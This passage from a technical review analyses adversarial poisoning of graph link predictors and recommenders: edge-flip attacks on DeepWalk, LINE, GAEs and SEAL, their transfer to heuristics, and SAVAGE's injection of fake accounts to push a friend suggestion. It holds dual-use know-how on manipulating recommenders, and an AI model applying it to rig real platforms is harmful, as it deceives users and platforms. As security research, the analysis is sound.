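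Qiu and colleagues also show that LINE, an embedding method that learns from direct links, factorises the same matrix with T = 1. node2vec factorises a different matrix, built from walks in which each step also depends on the previous one. The results assume that the vectors have enough dimensions to fit the matrix. The proof for DeepWalk also requires a connected, non-bipartite graph, so it does not cover a recommender's user-item graph, although the analysis of LINE does extend to bipartite graphs.

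### Estimating the effect of a flip without retraining

Bojchevski and Günnemann use the matrix to remove the inner level. The best K-dimensional vectors keep the K largest singular values of the matrix, which measure how much of it each dimension captures. DeepWalk's loss after training is the square root of the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. An attacker can compute this loss from the altered graph without any training.

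Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still be slow, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how they change. They start from the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u that solve A·u = λ·D·u, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Flipping the edge between i and j changes each eigenvalue to approximately

λ′ = λ + w · [2·u(i)·u(j) − λ·(u(i)² + u(j)²)],

with w = 1 for an added edge and w = −1 for a deleted one. If λ is 0.5, u(i) is 0.1 and u(j) is 0.2, adding the edge raises λ to 0.515. The attack goes as follows:

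1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
2. For each candidate flip, estimate the new eigenvalues with the formula.
3. Convert them into an upper bound on the singular values, and so into an estimate of DeepWalk's loss.
4. Make the f flips with the highest estimated loss.

The estimate leaves out the logarithm because no known method tracks singular values through it. Even so, its correlation with the true loss across 20,000 candidate flips on Cora was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based estimate. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues between flips did not help, whereas IGA depended on recomputing its gradient.

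### Transfer measured on the wrong task

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested transfer by deleting 250 or 500 edges from two citation networks, Cora (7,981 edges) and Citeseer (3,668), and retraining six models on what remained. The surrogate was DeepWalk's matrix. The task was to classify the papers by topic. The table gives the percentage change in F1, a measure of classification accuracy, after 500 deletions. The baseline deletes the most central edges.

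| Victim | Cora: attack | Cora: central edges | Citeseer: attack | Citeseer: central edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, direct factorisation | −5.2 | −0.7 | −9.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepWalk, original training | −4.7 | −1.2 | −11.5 | −2.3 |
| node2vec | −3.5 | −0.6 | −10.2 | −1.0 |
| Spectral embedding | −4.6 | −0.5 | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| Label propagation | −9.0 | −2.7 | −6.3 | −3.2 |
| GCN | −2.3 | −0.6 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

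The attack beat the rule on every model, but the GCN figures look noisy. On Cora, the GCN lost more after 250 deletions (3.3%) than after 500.

Bojchevski and Günnemann designed a separate attack for link prediction. It estimates how each flip changes the eigenvectors as well, and picks the flips that most reduce the average precision (AP) on a chosen set of pairs. AP averages the precision measured at the rank of each true link. Flipping about 12.5% of Cora's edges lowered AP by almost 10%. They tried this attack only on DeepWalk, so their transfer results are not direct evidence about link prediction.

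Gupta and Chakraborty (2021) reran the general attack in *VIKING* and measured both tasks. The next table shows their results on Cora after 1,000 deletions.

| Victim | Topic F1: clean | Random | Attack | Link AP: clean | Random | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, direct factorisation | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DeepWalk, original training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
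| node2vec | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LINE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| GCN | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The attack damaged every victim's topic classification more than random deletions did, but it was hardly different from random deletions in its effect on link prediction by the four embedding models. It lowered the AP by 0.01 more for node2vec and for DeepWalk by direct factorisation, but did slightly less damage than random deletions to LINE and to DeepWalk with its original training. Only the GCN lost clearly more AP from the attack than from random deletions, and it was already a poor link predictor because it had learned its vectors from topic labels. For the embedding models, transfer on node classification therefore hardly extended to link prediction, even with the same graph and the same kind of attack.

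One likely reason is that the link test is easier. Two randomly chosen unlinked nodes are usually far apart in the graph, so the vectors can lose much of their detail and still rank true links higher. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) compared nine embedding methods retrained on altered graphs and also found that node classification suffered more than recovery of the original graph's edges.

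### An attack designed for link prediction

Sun and colleagues aimed at link prediction from the start. They distinguish two goals. An integrity attack raises or lowers the score of one target pair, which is what Sammy wants. An availability attack makes the predictor worse over a whole set of pairs. With X(i) as the vector of node i, the attacker minimises one of these losses:

- Integrity: L = X(i)·X(j) to lower the pair's score, or its negative to raise it.
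- Availability: L = (sum of X(i)·X(j) over true links) − (sum of X(i)·X(j) over non-links).

To compute a gradient, they let every entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1. They also need to know how the trained vectors respond when the graph changes. Write F for the matrix that DeepWalk or LINE factorises, and Y(j) for the second vector that both methods learn for each node in its role as a neighbour. When training has finished, no small change to X(i) can improve the fit. That condition gives

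∂X(i)/∂F(i, j) = [sum of Y(j′)·Y(j′)ᵀ]⁻¹ · Y(j),

where j′ runs over the entries of row i that take part in the fit. The formula takes the place of retraining. The chain rule then leads from the loss to the vectors, from the vectors to F and from F to the edges. After a series of gradient steps, the attacker adds the missing edges whose entries have come closest to 1, or deletes the existing ones closest to 0.

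In tests on 32 target pairs per scenario, the integrity attack easily beat random additions at raising a pair's score. It mostly joined each node of the pair to the other's neighbours. Joining the pair to the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank (also called rooted PageRank) did about as well, so anyone in Sammy's position could get much of the benefit without the optimisation. The attacker could also change DeepWalk's scores without editing the target nodes' own edges, by linking one node's neighbours to the other's.

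The next table gives the AP under the availability attack after 300 changes, equal to about 6% of the links in Cora and 8% in Citeseer. The test set had equal numbers of links and non-links, so random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Graph and victim | Clean | Random additions | Attack, adding | Random deletions | Attack, deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
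| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.433 | 0.918 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.570 | 0.893 | 0.880 |

These are white-box results, with each attack computed for the model in its row. Adding edges worked far better than deleting them. Bojchevski and Günnemann found the opposite in their link-prediction attack, perhaps because they chose additions from a random sample of node pairs, while Sun and colleagues could consider every pair.

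An outsider would struggle to repeat these results. The attack computes its loss on the test pairs, so the attacker has to know which unrecorded links are real. A data publisher hiding private friendships knows this, but someone manipulating a recommender usually doesn't.

Sun and colleagues measured transfer on link prediction. They computed 200 edge additions or deletions on DeepWalk or LINE and tested them on DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, spectral clustering and a variational GAE. Additions again did more damage than deletions. Changes computed on DeepWalk transferred better than those from LINE, and the GAE lost the least. A lenient threshold could explain the GAE's strength in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but not here, because AP has no threshold. However, Sun and colleagues never computed an attack on the GAE, so their results show its resistance only to attacks computed on DeepWalk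 or LINE.

### Later tests on retrained predictors

*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) handles the inner level by retraining. Its attack, CLGA, trains a surrogate GNN to give each node similar vectors in two randomly altered copies of the graph. It then flips the edge that most increases the training loss, retrains the surrogate and repeats, so 100 flips require 100 rounds of training.

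DeepWalk and a GCN were then trained on the altered Cora graphs for link prediction. As CLGA's budget rose from 1% to 10% of the edges, DeepWalk's AUC fell from 0.880 to 0.839 and the GCN's from 0.867 to 0.815. Under Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack, DeepWalk's AUC fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. The attack computed on a GNN therefore harmed DeepWalk more than the one computed on DeepWalk's own matrix. The comparison includes no clean scores or random changes for these victims, so it ranks the attacks but doesn't show how much of the damage a simple rule for changing edges could have caused.

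In 2025, Li and colleagues attacked the variational GAE using an approximation that needs less computation. They trained a surrogate once on the clean graph, added up the attack loss from every round of training, and differentiated the total with respect to the edges. This "meta-gradient" accounts for an edge's effect on training as well as on the finished model. The table shows the share of 20 targets for which each attack succeeded after the victim retrained, with a budget of 1% of all links.

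| Attack | Cora: hide | Cora: promote | Citeseer: hide | Citeseer: promote | Pubmed: hide | Pubmed: promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| IGA | 25% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| DICE | 30% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| Meta-gradient | 45% | 100% | 45% | 100% | 40% | 90% |

Promoting a false link was much easier than hiding a true one. IGA no longer had any advantage over DICE, although it was far ahead against a fixed GAE in 2018. Retraining may have removed the advantage, but the budget also differs. A budget of 1% of the links allows about 54 changes per target on Cora and more than 440 on Pubmed. There were 20 targets, so a gap of five percentage points is one target.

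Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's layers or settings, but they use a variational GAE for both the attacker's model and the victim. Their results therefore show that poisoned edges remain effective after the victim retrains, but provide little evidence about transfer to a different kind of model. The 2026 experiment by Pu and colleagues tests that kind of transfer, but for predicting link weights.

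### How far a shared matrix explains transfer

The case for the matrix explanation is that DeepWalk, LINE and node2vec all depend on the probabilities of short walks, so an edge that matters to one should matter to the others. Chang and colleagues extend this idea by describing GCNs, DeepWalk and LINE as filters that spread information along edges, and they attack the filter instead of any particular model. They also prove that an attack built for a filter with a long reach can work on models with a shorter one. That would explain why Sun and colleagues' changes transferred better from DeepWalk, which covers several steps, than from LINE, which covers only one. But Chang and colleagues derive their theory for models that do not retrain, and they measure the attack's success on node classification.

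Mara and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. They added random edges to a Facebook graph and asked each method to recover the original links. Most methods, including NetMF, which factorises DeepWalk's matrix directly, kept an AUC close to 1 even with many extra edges. node2vec and LINE lost accuracy steadily. LINE's matrix is a special case of DeepWalk's, so the form of the matrix does not easily explain the difference. Mara and colleagues suggest that the training procedure is responsible, because node2vec and LINE learn partly from examples of unlinked pairs, and each added edge removes a potentially useful example. Carefully chosen edges might affect the methods more evenly than these random ones did.

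CLGA's success on DeepWalk also shows that the surrogate need not factorise the victim's matrix. The models may instead share a simpler trait, a reliance on short paths between nodes. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the surrogate's input even includes the number of neighbours that each pair of nodes shares. Short paths give an attacker a good idea of which edges to change when the victim model is hidden, but the gap between DeepWalk and LINE suggests that how far the victim's performance drops depends heavily on how it trains.

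## The attack on SEAL and the heuristics it resembles

If many predictors rely on short paths, a model that uses only the paths close to a pair of nodes should make a good surrogate. *Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang and Chen, 2018) introduced such a model, SEAL, and proved that Katz, PageRank and SimRank depend mainly on a pair's surroundings. When Lin and colleagues attacked SEAL in 2020, they cited this theory as a reason to expect the same edge changes to mislead the heuristics. Most of the heuristics did fail badly, but the attack picked its edges from a list that was already suited to misleading most of them. The theory also does not explain why preferential attachment usually survived.

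### How SEAL scores a pair

Where a GAE compares two node vectors, SEAL treats the surroundings of a pair as a small graph of its own and classifies that graph as "link" or "no link". Scoring a pair x, y takes three steps:

1. Take every node within h steps of x or y, and all the edges among these nodes. This is the pair's h-hop enclosing subgraph. Zhang and Chen set h to 1 or 2.
2. Label each node by its distances from x and y. The pair itself gets the label 1, a neighbour of both gets 2, and a node one step from x and two from y (or the reverse) gets 3.
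3. Feed the labelled subgraph to a GNN, which outputs the probability of a link.

SEAL learns from observed links and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs. For each observed link between nodes x and y, it first removes the edge between them, which would otherwise reveal the label.

The labels make shared neighbours easy for the GNN to pick out, but the GNN can also learn other patterns. On a network of internet routers, SEAL reached an AUC of 0.964, while none of eight heuristics exceeded 0.565. SEAL must have used a pattern there that the heuristics miss, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack on that pattern to transfer to them.

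SEAL's approach is still in use. *Instance Discrimination for Link Prediction* (2026) describes SEAL as one of the first frameworks to combine GNNs with structural features, and lists ELPH, BUDDY and NCNC among its successors. NCNC, for example, combines the vectors of a pair's shared neighbours with those of the pair. The structural features that make these models accurate may also make them fragile. *CORE* (2024) reports that SEAL, ELPH and NCNC were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than the other predictors it tested.

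### The gamma-decaying theory

Katz and PageRank seem to need the whole graph, since they add up paths of every length. Zhang and Chen showed that they share a form in which long paths count for less and less:

H(x, y) = η · [γ·f(x, y, 1) + γ²·f(x, y, 2) + γ³·f(x, y, 3) + …]

Here γ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, η is a positive constant, and f(x, y, l) is a non-negative quantity that depends on walks of length l. A walk is a path that may revisit nodes. Anyone can approximate such a heuristic from the enclosing subgraph if two conditions hold:

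- f(x, y, l) is at most λˡ, for some λ smaller than 1/γ. The terms then shrink faster than f can grow.
- The h-hop subgraph contains enough information to compute f(x, y, l) for every l up to a·h + b, where a and b are whole numbers and a is positive.

The proof keeps the terms that the subgraph supplies and drops the rest. The dropped terms add up to no more than a geometric series, so

error ≤ η · (γλ)^(a·h + b + 1) / (1 − γλ).

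Because γλ is below 1, the bound shrinks exponentially as h grows.

The h-hop subgraph around x and y contains every walk from x to y of up to 2h + 1 steps. Any node outside the subgraph is at least h + 1 steps from both x and y, so a walk between them through that node has at least 2h + 2 steps. A one-hop subgraph therefore contains all walks of up to three steps, and a two-hop subgraph contains all walks of up to five.

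For the Katz index, γ is the damping factor β and f counts the walks of length l. If no node has more than d neighbours, there are at most dˡ such walks, so the first condition holds whenever d is below 1/β. With β = 0.0005, a common choice, the condition holds if every node has fewer than 2,000 neighbours.

For rooted PageRank, let α be the probability that the walker continues instead of returning to x. Then γ is α, η is 1 − α, and f is the probability that a walk from x is at y after exactly l steps. A probability can't exceed 1, so the first condition always holds. Zhang and Chen take the second condition to hold up to 2h + 1 steps, which slightly overstates the range. The chance of stepping from a shared neighbour to y depends on all of that neighbour's edges, and a one-hop subgraph leaves some of them out. Adding one more hop fixes the argument.

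SimRank uses two walkers that start at x and y and move at the same time. Here f is the probability that they first meet after l steps. The subgraph covers only values of l up to h, because both walkers may move away from the pair.

*CGLE* (2025) still builds on this theorem, but the guarantee is weak at the values of h that SEAL uses. With α = 0.85, the bound on the PageRank error is 0.85^(2h + 2), which is 0.38 for a two-hop subgraph and falls below 0.01 only at 14 hops. For Katz, with β = 0.0005 and at most 100 neighbours per node, the one-hop bound is about 26 times the score that one shared neighbour contributes. The real errors are probably much smaller than these bounds. Zhang and Chen's experiment, in which accuracy typically stopped improving once h reached 3, is better evidence for using small subgraphs than the theorem is.

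The argument has a more basic gap when applied to transfer. The theorem concerns what can be computed from the subgraph, but two formulas can use the same subgraph and respond quite differently to a changed edge. Preferential attachment needs only the two nodes' degrees, which can be computed exactly from a one-hop subgraph. If a common subgraph were enough for transfer, the attack on SEAL should have misled preferential attachment more easily than it misled Katz.

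### Two ways to search for edges

Lin and colleagues' attacker has full access to a trained SEAL model, which is never retrained. The attacker may not change the edge between x and y, and the budget is the sum of the degrees of x and y. The attack also rejects any change that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution.

IGA's gradient method does not work on SEAL because deleting the edge between x and a shared neighbour changes the adjacency matrix and also that neighbour's distance from x, and therefore its label. Lin and colleagues instead try possible changes, extract the new subgraph each time, and keep the change that moves SEAL's prediction furthest towards the wrong answer. They repeat this until the prediction flips or the budget runs out. Their two search methods differ in which changes they try.

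The first, greedy graph structure perturbation (GGSP), considers any edge with at least one end within h − 1 steps of x or y. With a one-hop subgraph, that means every existing or possible edge at x or y themselves. The second, optimized graph structure perturbation (OGSP), considers only changes meant to affect common neighbours, which it defines broadly as nodes within h steps of both x and y:

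- To hide a link, it deletes edges among the common neighbours.
- To promote a link, it connects a node near x to y's side (or the reverse), or adds two edges at once to connect an outside node to both sides.

OGSP was about ten times faster than GGSP on Celegans, a network of worm neurons, and nearly as effective on most graphs. On USAir, a network of airports, OGSP fooled SEAL for 98% of targets and GGSP for 96%. OGSP's success rate was about five percentage points lower than GGSP's on Celegans and on PB, a network of political blogs. The gap was wider on the co-authorship network NS, where OGSP fooled SEAL for 79% of targets and GGSP for 100%.

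Lin and colleagues also limited the attacker to manipulating a random quarter of the nodes, and GGSP still fooled SEAL for 66% to 98% of targets, depending on the graph. Pairs with a higher total degree were harder to attack. On USAir, under this limit, the attack succeeded for 91% of pairs whose degrees added up to less than 30, but for only 44% of those with a sum of 90 or more.

The transfer test used OGSP, so the attack's success against neighbour-based heuristics was partly built into the test. OGSP looks for changes that remove or create common neighbours, and SEAL is used only to choose among them. The common-neighbours score was therefore likely to move in the intended direction.

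*Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (Zhou, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks without SEAL on nine local indices, including common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation. To hide a single link from any of these indices, the best edges to delete are always between the pair and its shared neighbours, and an attacker can find them quickly from the index's formula. The best deletions against Katz are much harder to find, but no deletion can raise a Katz score. By the same reasoning, no added edge can lower one. Every change OGSP makes therefore either moves the Katz score in the direction the attacker wants or leaves it unchanged.

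In *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that a rule that removes edges to shared neighbours lowered the AUC of the same nine indices. The rule also helped hide a single link in a telephone network of 248,763 people with only ten changes. Lin and colleagues do not report choosing at random from OGSP's list of changes or testing GGSP on the heuristics. Either test could have measured how much the SEAL surrogate added, which cannot be determined from their results.

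### Results on the heuristics

In each of five runs, Lin and colleagues drew ten links and ten non-links at random from the test pairs that SEAL classified correctly. The table gives the average AUC before and after the attack. WLK, a classifier that compares subgraphs by counting small tree-shaped patterns in them, is the only victim model with a training phase.

| Predictor | USAir | NS | Celegans | PB |
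|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL (the surrogate) | 0.967 → 0.002 | 0.987 → 0.000 | 0.872 → 0.233 | 0.940 → 0.277 |
| Common neighbours | 0.926 → 0.139 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.834 → 0.263 | 0.908 → 0.564 |
| Jaccard | 0.902 → 0.346 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.782 → 0.094 | 0.859 → 0.151 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.943 → 0.591 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.187 | 0.913 → 0.510 |
| Resource allocation | 0.947 → 0.246 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.853 → 0.152 | 0.916 → 0.400 |
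| Katz | 0.910 → 0.780 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.300 | 0.919 → 0.590 |
| PageRank | 0.920 → 0.187 | 0.934 → 0.100 | 0.881 → 0.367 | 0.934 → 0.603 |
| SimRank | 0.790 → 0.083 | 0.935 → 0.170 | 0.751 → 0.190 | 0.766 → 0.082 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.843 → 0.827 | 0.631 → 0.178 | 0.745 → 0.703 | 0.899 → 0.881 |
| WLK | 0.960 → 0.517 | 0.982 → 0.467 | 0.880 → 0.508 | 0.929 → 0.500 |

Common neighbours' AUC of 0.139 on USAir means that a true link scores higher than a non-link in only about 14% of comparisons, so the ranking is mostly reversed. On NS, its AUC is 0.000, so every non-link scored strictly higher than every link. Someone who knew which pairs the attacker had targeted could reverse the ranking and recover the right answers.

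WLK ended close to 0.5 on all four graphs, so its scores no longer separated the target links from the non-links, but the ranking wasn't reversed. The attack may have lowered the links' scores without raising those of the non-links, which would leave both groups with similar scores. This is a guess, because Lin and colleagues don't report results for links and non-links separately.

The clean and attacked figures also seem to come from different sets of pairs. SEAL classified every target correctly before the attack, so every target link scored above every target non-link, and its clean AUC on the targets would have to be exactly 1. The table lists 0.967 for USAir and 0.872 for Celegans, so the clean figures must come from a wider set, perhaps the whole test set. The drops for the other predictors are therefore approximate, although most are far too large for the difference in sets to explain.

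In the NS column, five heuristics fall from 0.934 to 0.000, but these are hardly five separate pieces of evidence. In such a sparse graph, the formulas mainly measure whether a pair shares a neighbour at all, which is probably why their clean scores are also identical.

The Katz result on USAir is puzzling. With a small damping factor, Katz ranks pairs by their number of shared neighbours and uses longer paths only to break ties. It could then be right only in comparisons that common neighbours got right or tied, which were at most 28% of the total, since the AUC of common neighbours was 0.139. Katz reached 78%. Longer paths must therefore have counted heavily, perhaps because Lin and colleagues chose a larger damping factor than usual. They do not give its value. Adamic-Adar and resource allocation also scored surprisingly differently on USAir, at 0.591 and 0.246, given that they differ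 only in how strongly they discount popular neighbours. These anomalies make the order in which the heuristics collapsed less clear than the general collapse.

Trappolini and colleagues also saw heuristic scores move in the attacker's favour after an attack on a GNN. In the attack on SEAL, SEAL was among the easiest models to fool, whereas the surrogate in Chen and colleagues' experiments with IGA was the hardest. On Celegans and PB, however, Jaccard and SimRank ended lower than SEAL, so this attack also harmed some victims more than its surrogate.

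### Preferential attachment and the sparse graph

Lin and colleagues write that the attack failed to transfer to preferential attachment, and suspect this is because the formula depends only on the degrees of the two nodes and not on which neighbours they have. *Why Weighting Matters* (Shi and Meyer, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this description of the formula. In its model, nodes have positions in a curved space and link when they are close, and preferential attachment is the rough estimate of distance available when nothing is known about shared neighbours.

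The explanation fits USAir, Celegans and PB, where the AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. It does not fit NS, where the AUC fell from 0.631 to 0.178, and Lin and colleagues do not address this exception. With ten links and ten non-links per run, chance would typically move a five-run average by about 0.06, so it is not a plausible cause of the drop on NS.

NS has a much lower average degree (3.45) than USAir (12.81), Celegans (14.46) and PB (27.36). Adding or deleting an edge at x or y changes that node's degree and its neighbours, and the change is proportionally larger when the node has few edges. For example, if x and y are linked and share two neighbours, deleting x's edge to one and y's edge to the other leaves them with no shared neighbours. If x and y are not linked and share no neighbours, connecting an outside node to both gives them one. Each change involves two edges.

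| Pair | Common neighbours | Jaccard | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, 3 neighbours at each end | 2 → 0 | 0.50 → 0 | 9 → 4 |
| Non-link, 3 neighbours at each end | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.14 | 9 → 16 |
| Link, 30 neighbours at each end | 2 → 0 | 0.034 → 0 | 900 → 841 |
| Non-link, 30 neighbours at each end | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.016 | 900 → 961 |

The common-neighbours and Jaccard rankings reverse at both degrees. The preferential-attachment scores start tied, but afterwards the non-link's score is four times the link's at low degree and only 14% higher at high degree. To keep a higher score than the non-link at low degree, the link would have had to start with six neighbours at each end, twice as many as the non-link. At high degree, 33 would have been enough.

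Whether that reverses the ranking over many pairs also depends on how far apart links and non-links were beforehand. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, explain why preferential attachment is accurate. A node with k edges appears k times in the list of edges, so the ends of a randomly chosen link tend to have high degrees, while the nodes in a randomly chosen non-link have typical ones. If the logarithms of the degrees are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula for the AUC simplifies to Φ(σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The AUC then depends on the spread of the degrees but not on their average.

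This makes it possible to roughly separate the two explanations. The clean AUCs correspond to σ = 0.33 for NS and σ = 1.01 for USAir. If an attack multiplies every non-link's score relative to every link's by F, the AUC becomes Φ(σ − ln F / (2σ)). The next table applies the two factors from the hand-worked example.

| Attack | Narrow spread, as on NS | Wide spread, as on USAir |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.84 |
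| 30 neighbours at each end (F = 1.14) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 3 neighbours at each end (F = 4) | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Low degree accounts for most of the damage, but the ranking reverses only when the degrees are also similar. If they varied widely, preferential attachment would still rank most links above most non-links after the stronger attack. Lin and colleagues' result on NS, 0.178, corresponds to a factor of about 2.3, which is smaller than in the example. The smaller factor is plausible because their attack stops as soon as SEAL's prediction flips. In the one NS example they illustrate, a single added edge was enough to flip it.

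This calculation is an inference that assumes the attack changes about as many edges on a dense graph as on a sparse one. Lin and colleagues do not report how many edges they changed, and the budget grows with degree. Deleting a third of the edges at both x and y lowers the preferential-attachment score by the same proportion whether the nodes have three neighbours or thirty. The small drops on the denser graphs suggest that the attack did not do this, or that many of its changes avoided x and y, as OGSP allows when h is 2. A direct test would be to thin out USAir until its average degree matched that of NS, repeat the attack and count the changes at x and y.

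Zhang and Chen's results on unattacked graphs offer some independent support. Preferential attachment had AUCs of 0.443 on a power grid and 0.476 on the router network, which have average degrees of 2.67 and 2.49. Holding out a link for testing lowers the degree of both its endpoints by one. In graphs this sparse, that alone may cancel the advantage that high-degree nodes give to true links.

Waniek and colleagues found that, in artificial networks, the nine neighbour-based indices tended to become less resistant to attack as the average degree rose, so sparse graphs are not always easier to attack.

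Preferential attachment's stability on the other three graphs does not make it a safe choice for a recommender either. Lin and colleagues drew their non-links at random, which inflates its score. Across 90 graphs, Aiyappa and colleagues found that its average AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.54 when the non-links had the same bias towards popular nodes as the links, and it dropped from 13th to last among 26 methods. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 0.976 to 0.550. The attack did little damage to preferential attachment on dense graphs, but the performance that remained came mainly from telling popular nodes from unpopular ones.

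## Injected accounts that seek a recommendation

In the friend-suggestion example, Sammy wants a social network to recommend Sammy's account to Terry, and can open fake accounts to help. Trappolini and colleagues designed their 2022 attack, SAVAGE, for an attacker in this position.

The graph is directed, and an edge from Terry to Sammy means that Terry follows Sammy. Sammy wants the recommender to suggest that edge, but can add or delete only edges that start at accounts Sammy controls.

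The known model is a two-layer GNN followed by a small network that turns two node vectors into a score. Trappolini and colleagues define an account's vector so that it depends on the accounts it follows and the accounts those follow. They choose pairs in which neither account is within two steps of the other, and assume that the attack leaves Terry's vector unchanged. The attack works by changing Sammy's vector. A fake account helps once Sammy follows it, because the accounts that the fake one follows then affect Sammy's vector.

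### A price on every edge and account

An attacker with a fixed budget has no reason to spend less than all of it. SAVAGE instead puts a price on each change and minimises

L = −ln s + β · (edges changed) + γ · (accounts injected),

where s is the GNN's score for the edge from Terry to Sammy. The first term falls from 2.3 to 0.5 as s rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The constants β and γ decide how much score the attacker gives up to save an edge or an account. Trappolini and colleagues set both to 0.8 on most graphs.

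Edges are either present or absent, so the attacker can't minimise this loss by gradient descent directly. SAVAGE first treats them as continuous:

1. Give every edge that the attacker could change a number between −1 and 1, using the tanh function to keep it in that range. Positive numbers lean towards adding the edge and negative ones towards deleting it.
2. Add these numbers to the adjacency matrix, compute the loss and adjust all of them by gradient descent.
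3. At the end, add the edges with numbers of at least 0.5, delete those at −0.5 or below, and ignore the rest.
4. Correct impossible entries. Adding an edge that already exists gives 2, which becomes 1, and deleting a missing one gives −1, which becomes 0.

IGA commits to one edge per round, whereas SAVAGE adjusts all the candidates together and rounds their values afterward. Rounding can discard edges that counted during the search. For example, ten candidates at 0.4 add up to four full edges during the search, but all ten disappear at the threshold. The starting values also affect the success rate, which on a synthetic graph was 90% of pairs with random values but only 45% with values just below 1.

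SAVAGE does not optimise the profiles of the fake accounts. By default it copies features from existing accounts and adds a little noise.

### Success against the known GNN

The table shows the share of pairs whose score rose above 0.6, with the average number of injected accounts in brackets. The adapted IGA also injects accounts. The random baseline adds or removes connections and activates fake accounts with a probability of 0.75.

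| Graph | SAVAGE | SAVAGE, starting from IGA's result | Adapted IGA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 75% (58) | 75% (61) | 60% (100) | 10% (75) |
| GPlus | 80% (36) | 97% (39) | 23% (50) | 0% (37) |
| Citation2 | 85% (13) | 100% (7) | 90% (50) | 0% (39) |
| Wikipedia votes | 100% (14) | 60% (10) | 40% (50) | 5% (37) |

SAVAGE clearly beat the random baseline. It used fewer accounts than the adapted IGA on every graph and had a higher success rate on all but Citation2, a sparse citation network. The two penalties lowered SAVAGE's success rate on Twitter from 95% to 75% of pairs, but without them it needed 95 accounts. Even with them, it used 58 fake accounts to influence one person's recommendations in a sample of only 7,500 users. Trappolini and colleagues do not report how many edges those accounts created, so the full size of the attack is unknown.

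A score above 0.6 does not guarantee Sammy a place on Terry's list either. The GPlus model classified 81% of its test pairs correctly at that threshold. If it misclassified links and non-links at the same rate, about 19% of unlinked pairs would score above 0.6. The sampled graph has 6,900 accounts, and the average account follows about 400 of them. A typical user would then have about 1,200 unfollowed accounts above the threshold, and the list has room for perhaps ten.

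### The transfer test

To test transfer, Trappolini and colleagues computed perturbations on the GNN for 20 pairs. They report the average lift in heuristic score, which is a pair's score after the attack relative to its score before.

| Heuristic | Average lift |
|---|---|
| Katz | 300,000× |
| Jaccard | 93× |
| Common neighbours | 70× |
| Adamic-Adar | 61× |
| SimRank | 20× |
| Preferential attachment | 3.4× |
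| Resource allocation | 2.9× |
| PageRank | 1.2× |

They conclude that the attacks "successfully transfer to different black-box methods", and the abstract of the 2024 journal version by Trappolini and colleagues repeats the claim. In the 2022 test, edges chosen to fool a GNN also tended to raise heuristic scores, including those from formulas that work quite differently from one another. But a recommender ranks candidates, and the lifts don't measure how Sammy scores against the other candidates.

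Preferential attachment multiplies every candidate's score by Terry's degree, so only the candidates' own degrees affect their order. Suppose the whole lift of 3.4 comes from Sammy's degree. On the Twitter graph, the attack would then raise that degree from the median, 28.5, to the mean, 97. If the degrees follow a lognormal distribution, about 22% of accounts lie above the mean. Sammy would climb from roughly 3,750th place to 1,600th, which is still too low to change a list of ten suggestions.

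But even a lift of 1.2, as with PageRank, could be enough to put Sammy on the list if Sammy starts just outside it. The size of a lift is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the scores near the top of the list.

### What a seventyfold increase could mean

The lift for common neighbours sounds large but may not settle the matter, because the starting score may well have been zero, and the ratio is undefined for a rise from zero. If Sammy and Terry did go from one shared account to 70, Sammy would probably rank near the top.

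Whether the starting scores were zero depends on how Trappolini and colleagues treated the direction of edges. If they ignored direction when they chose distant pairs, no pair shared a neighbour, so common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation all started at zero. If they respected direction, as their definition implies, Sammy and Terry could both have followed the same news account even if neither could reach the other in two steps, so their starting scores could have been above zero. Neither the 2022 paper nor the instructions published with its code explain how Trappolini and colleagues calculated the ratios or handled zeros.

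The choice makes an enormous difference. Each method in the next table gives a lift of 70 for common neighbours.

| Method | Average shared accounts before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Divide one average by the other, when one pair in 20 starts with one shared account | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| Add 0.1 to every score before dividing | 0 | 6.9 |
| Add 1 to every score before dividing | 0 | 69 |

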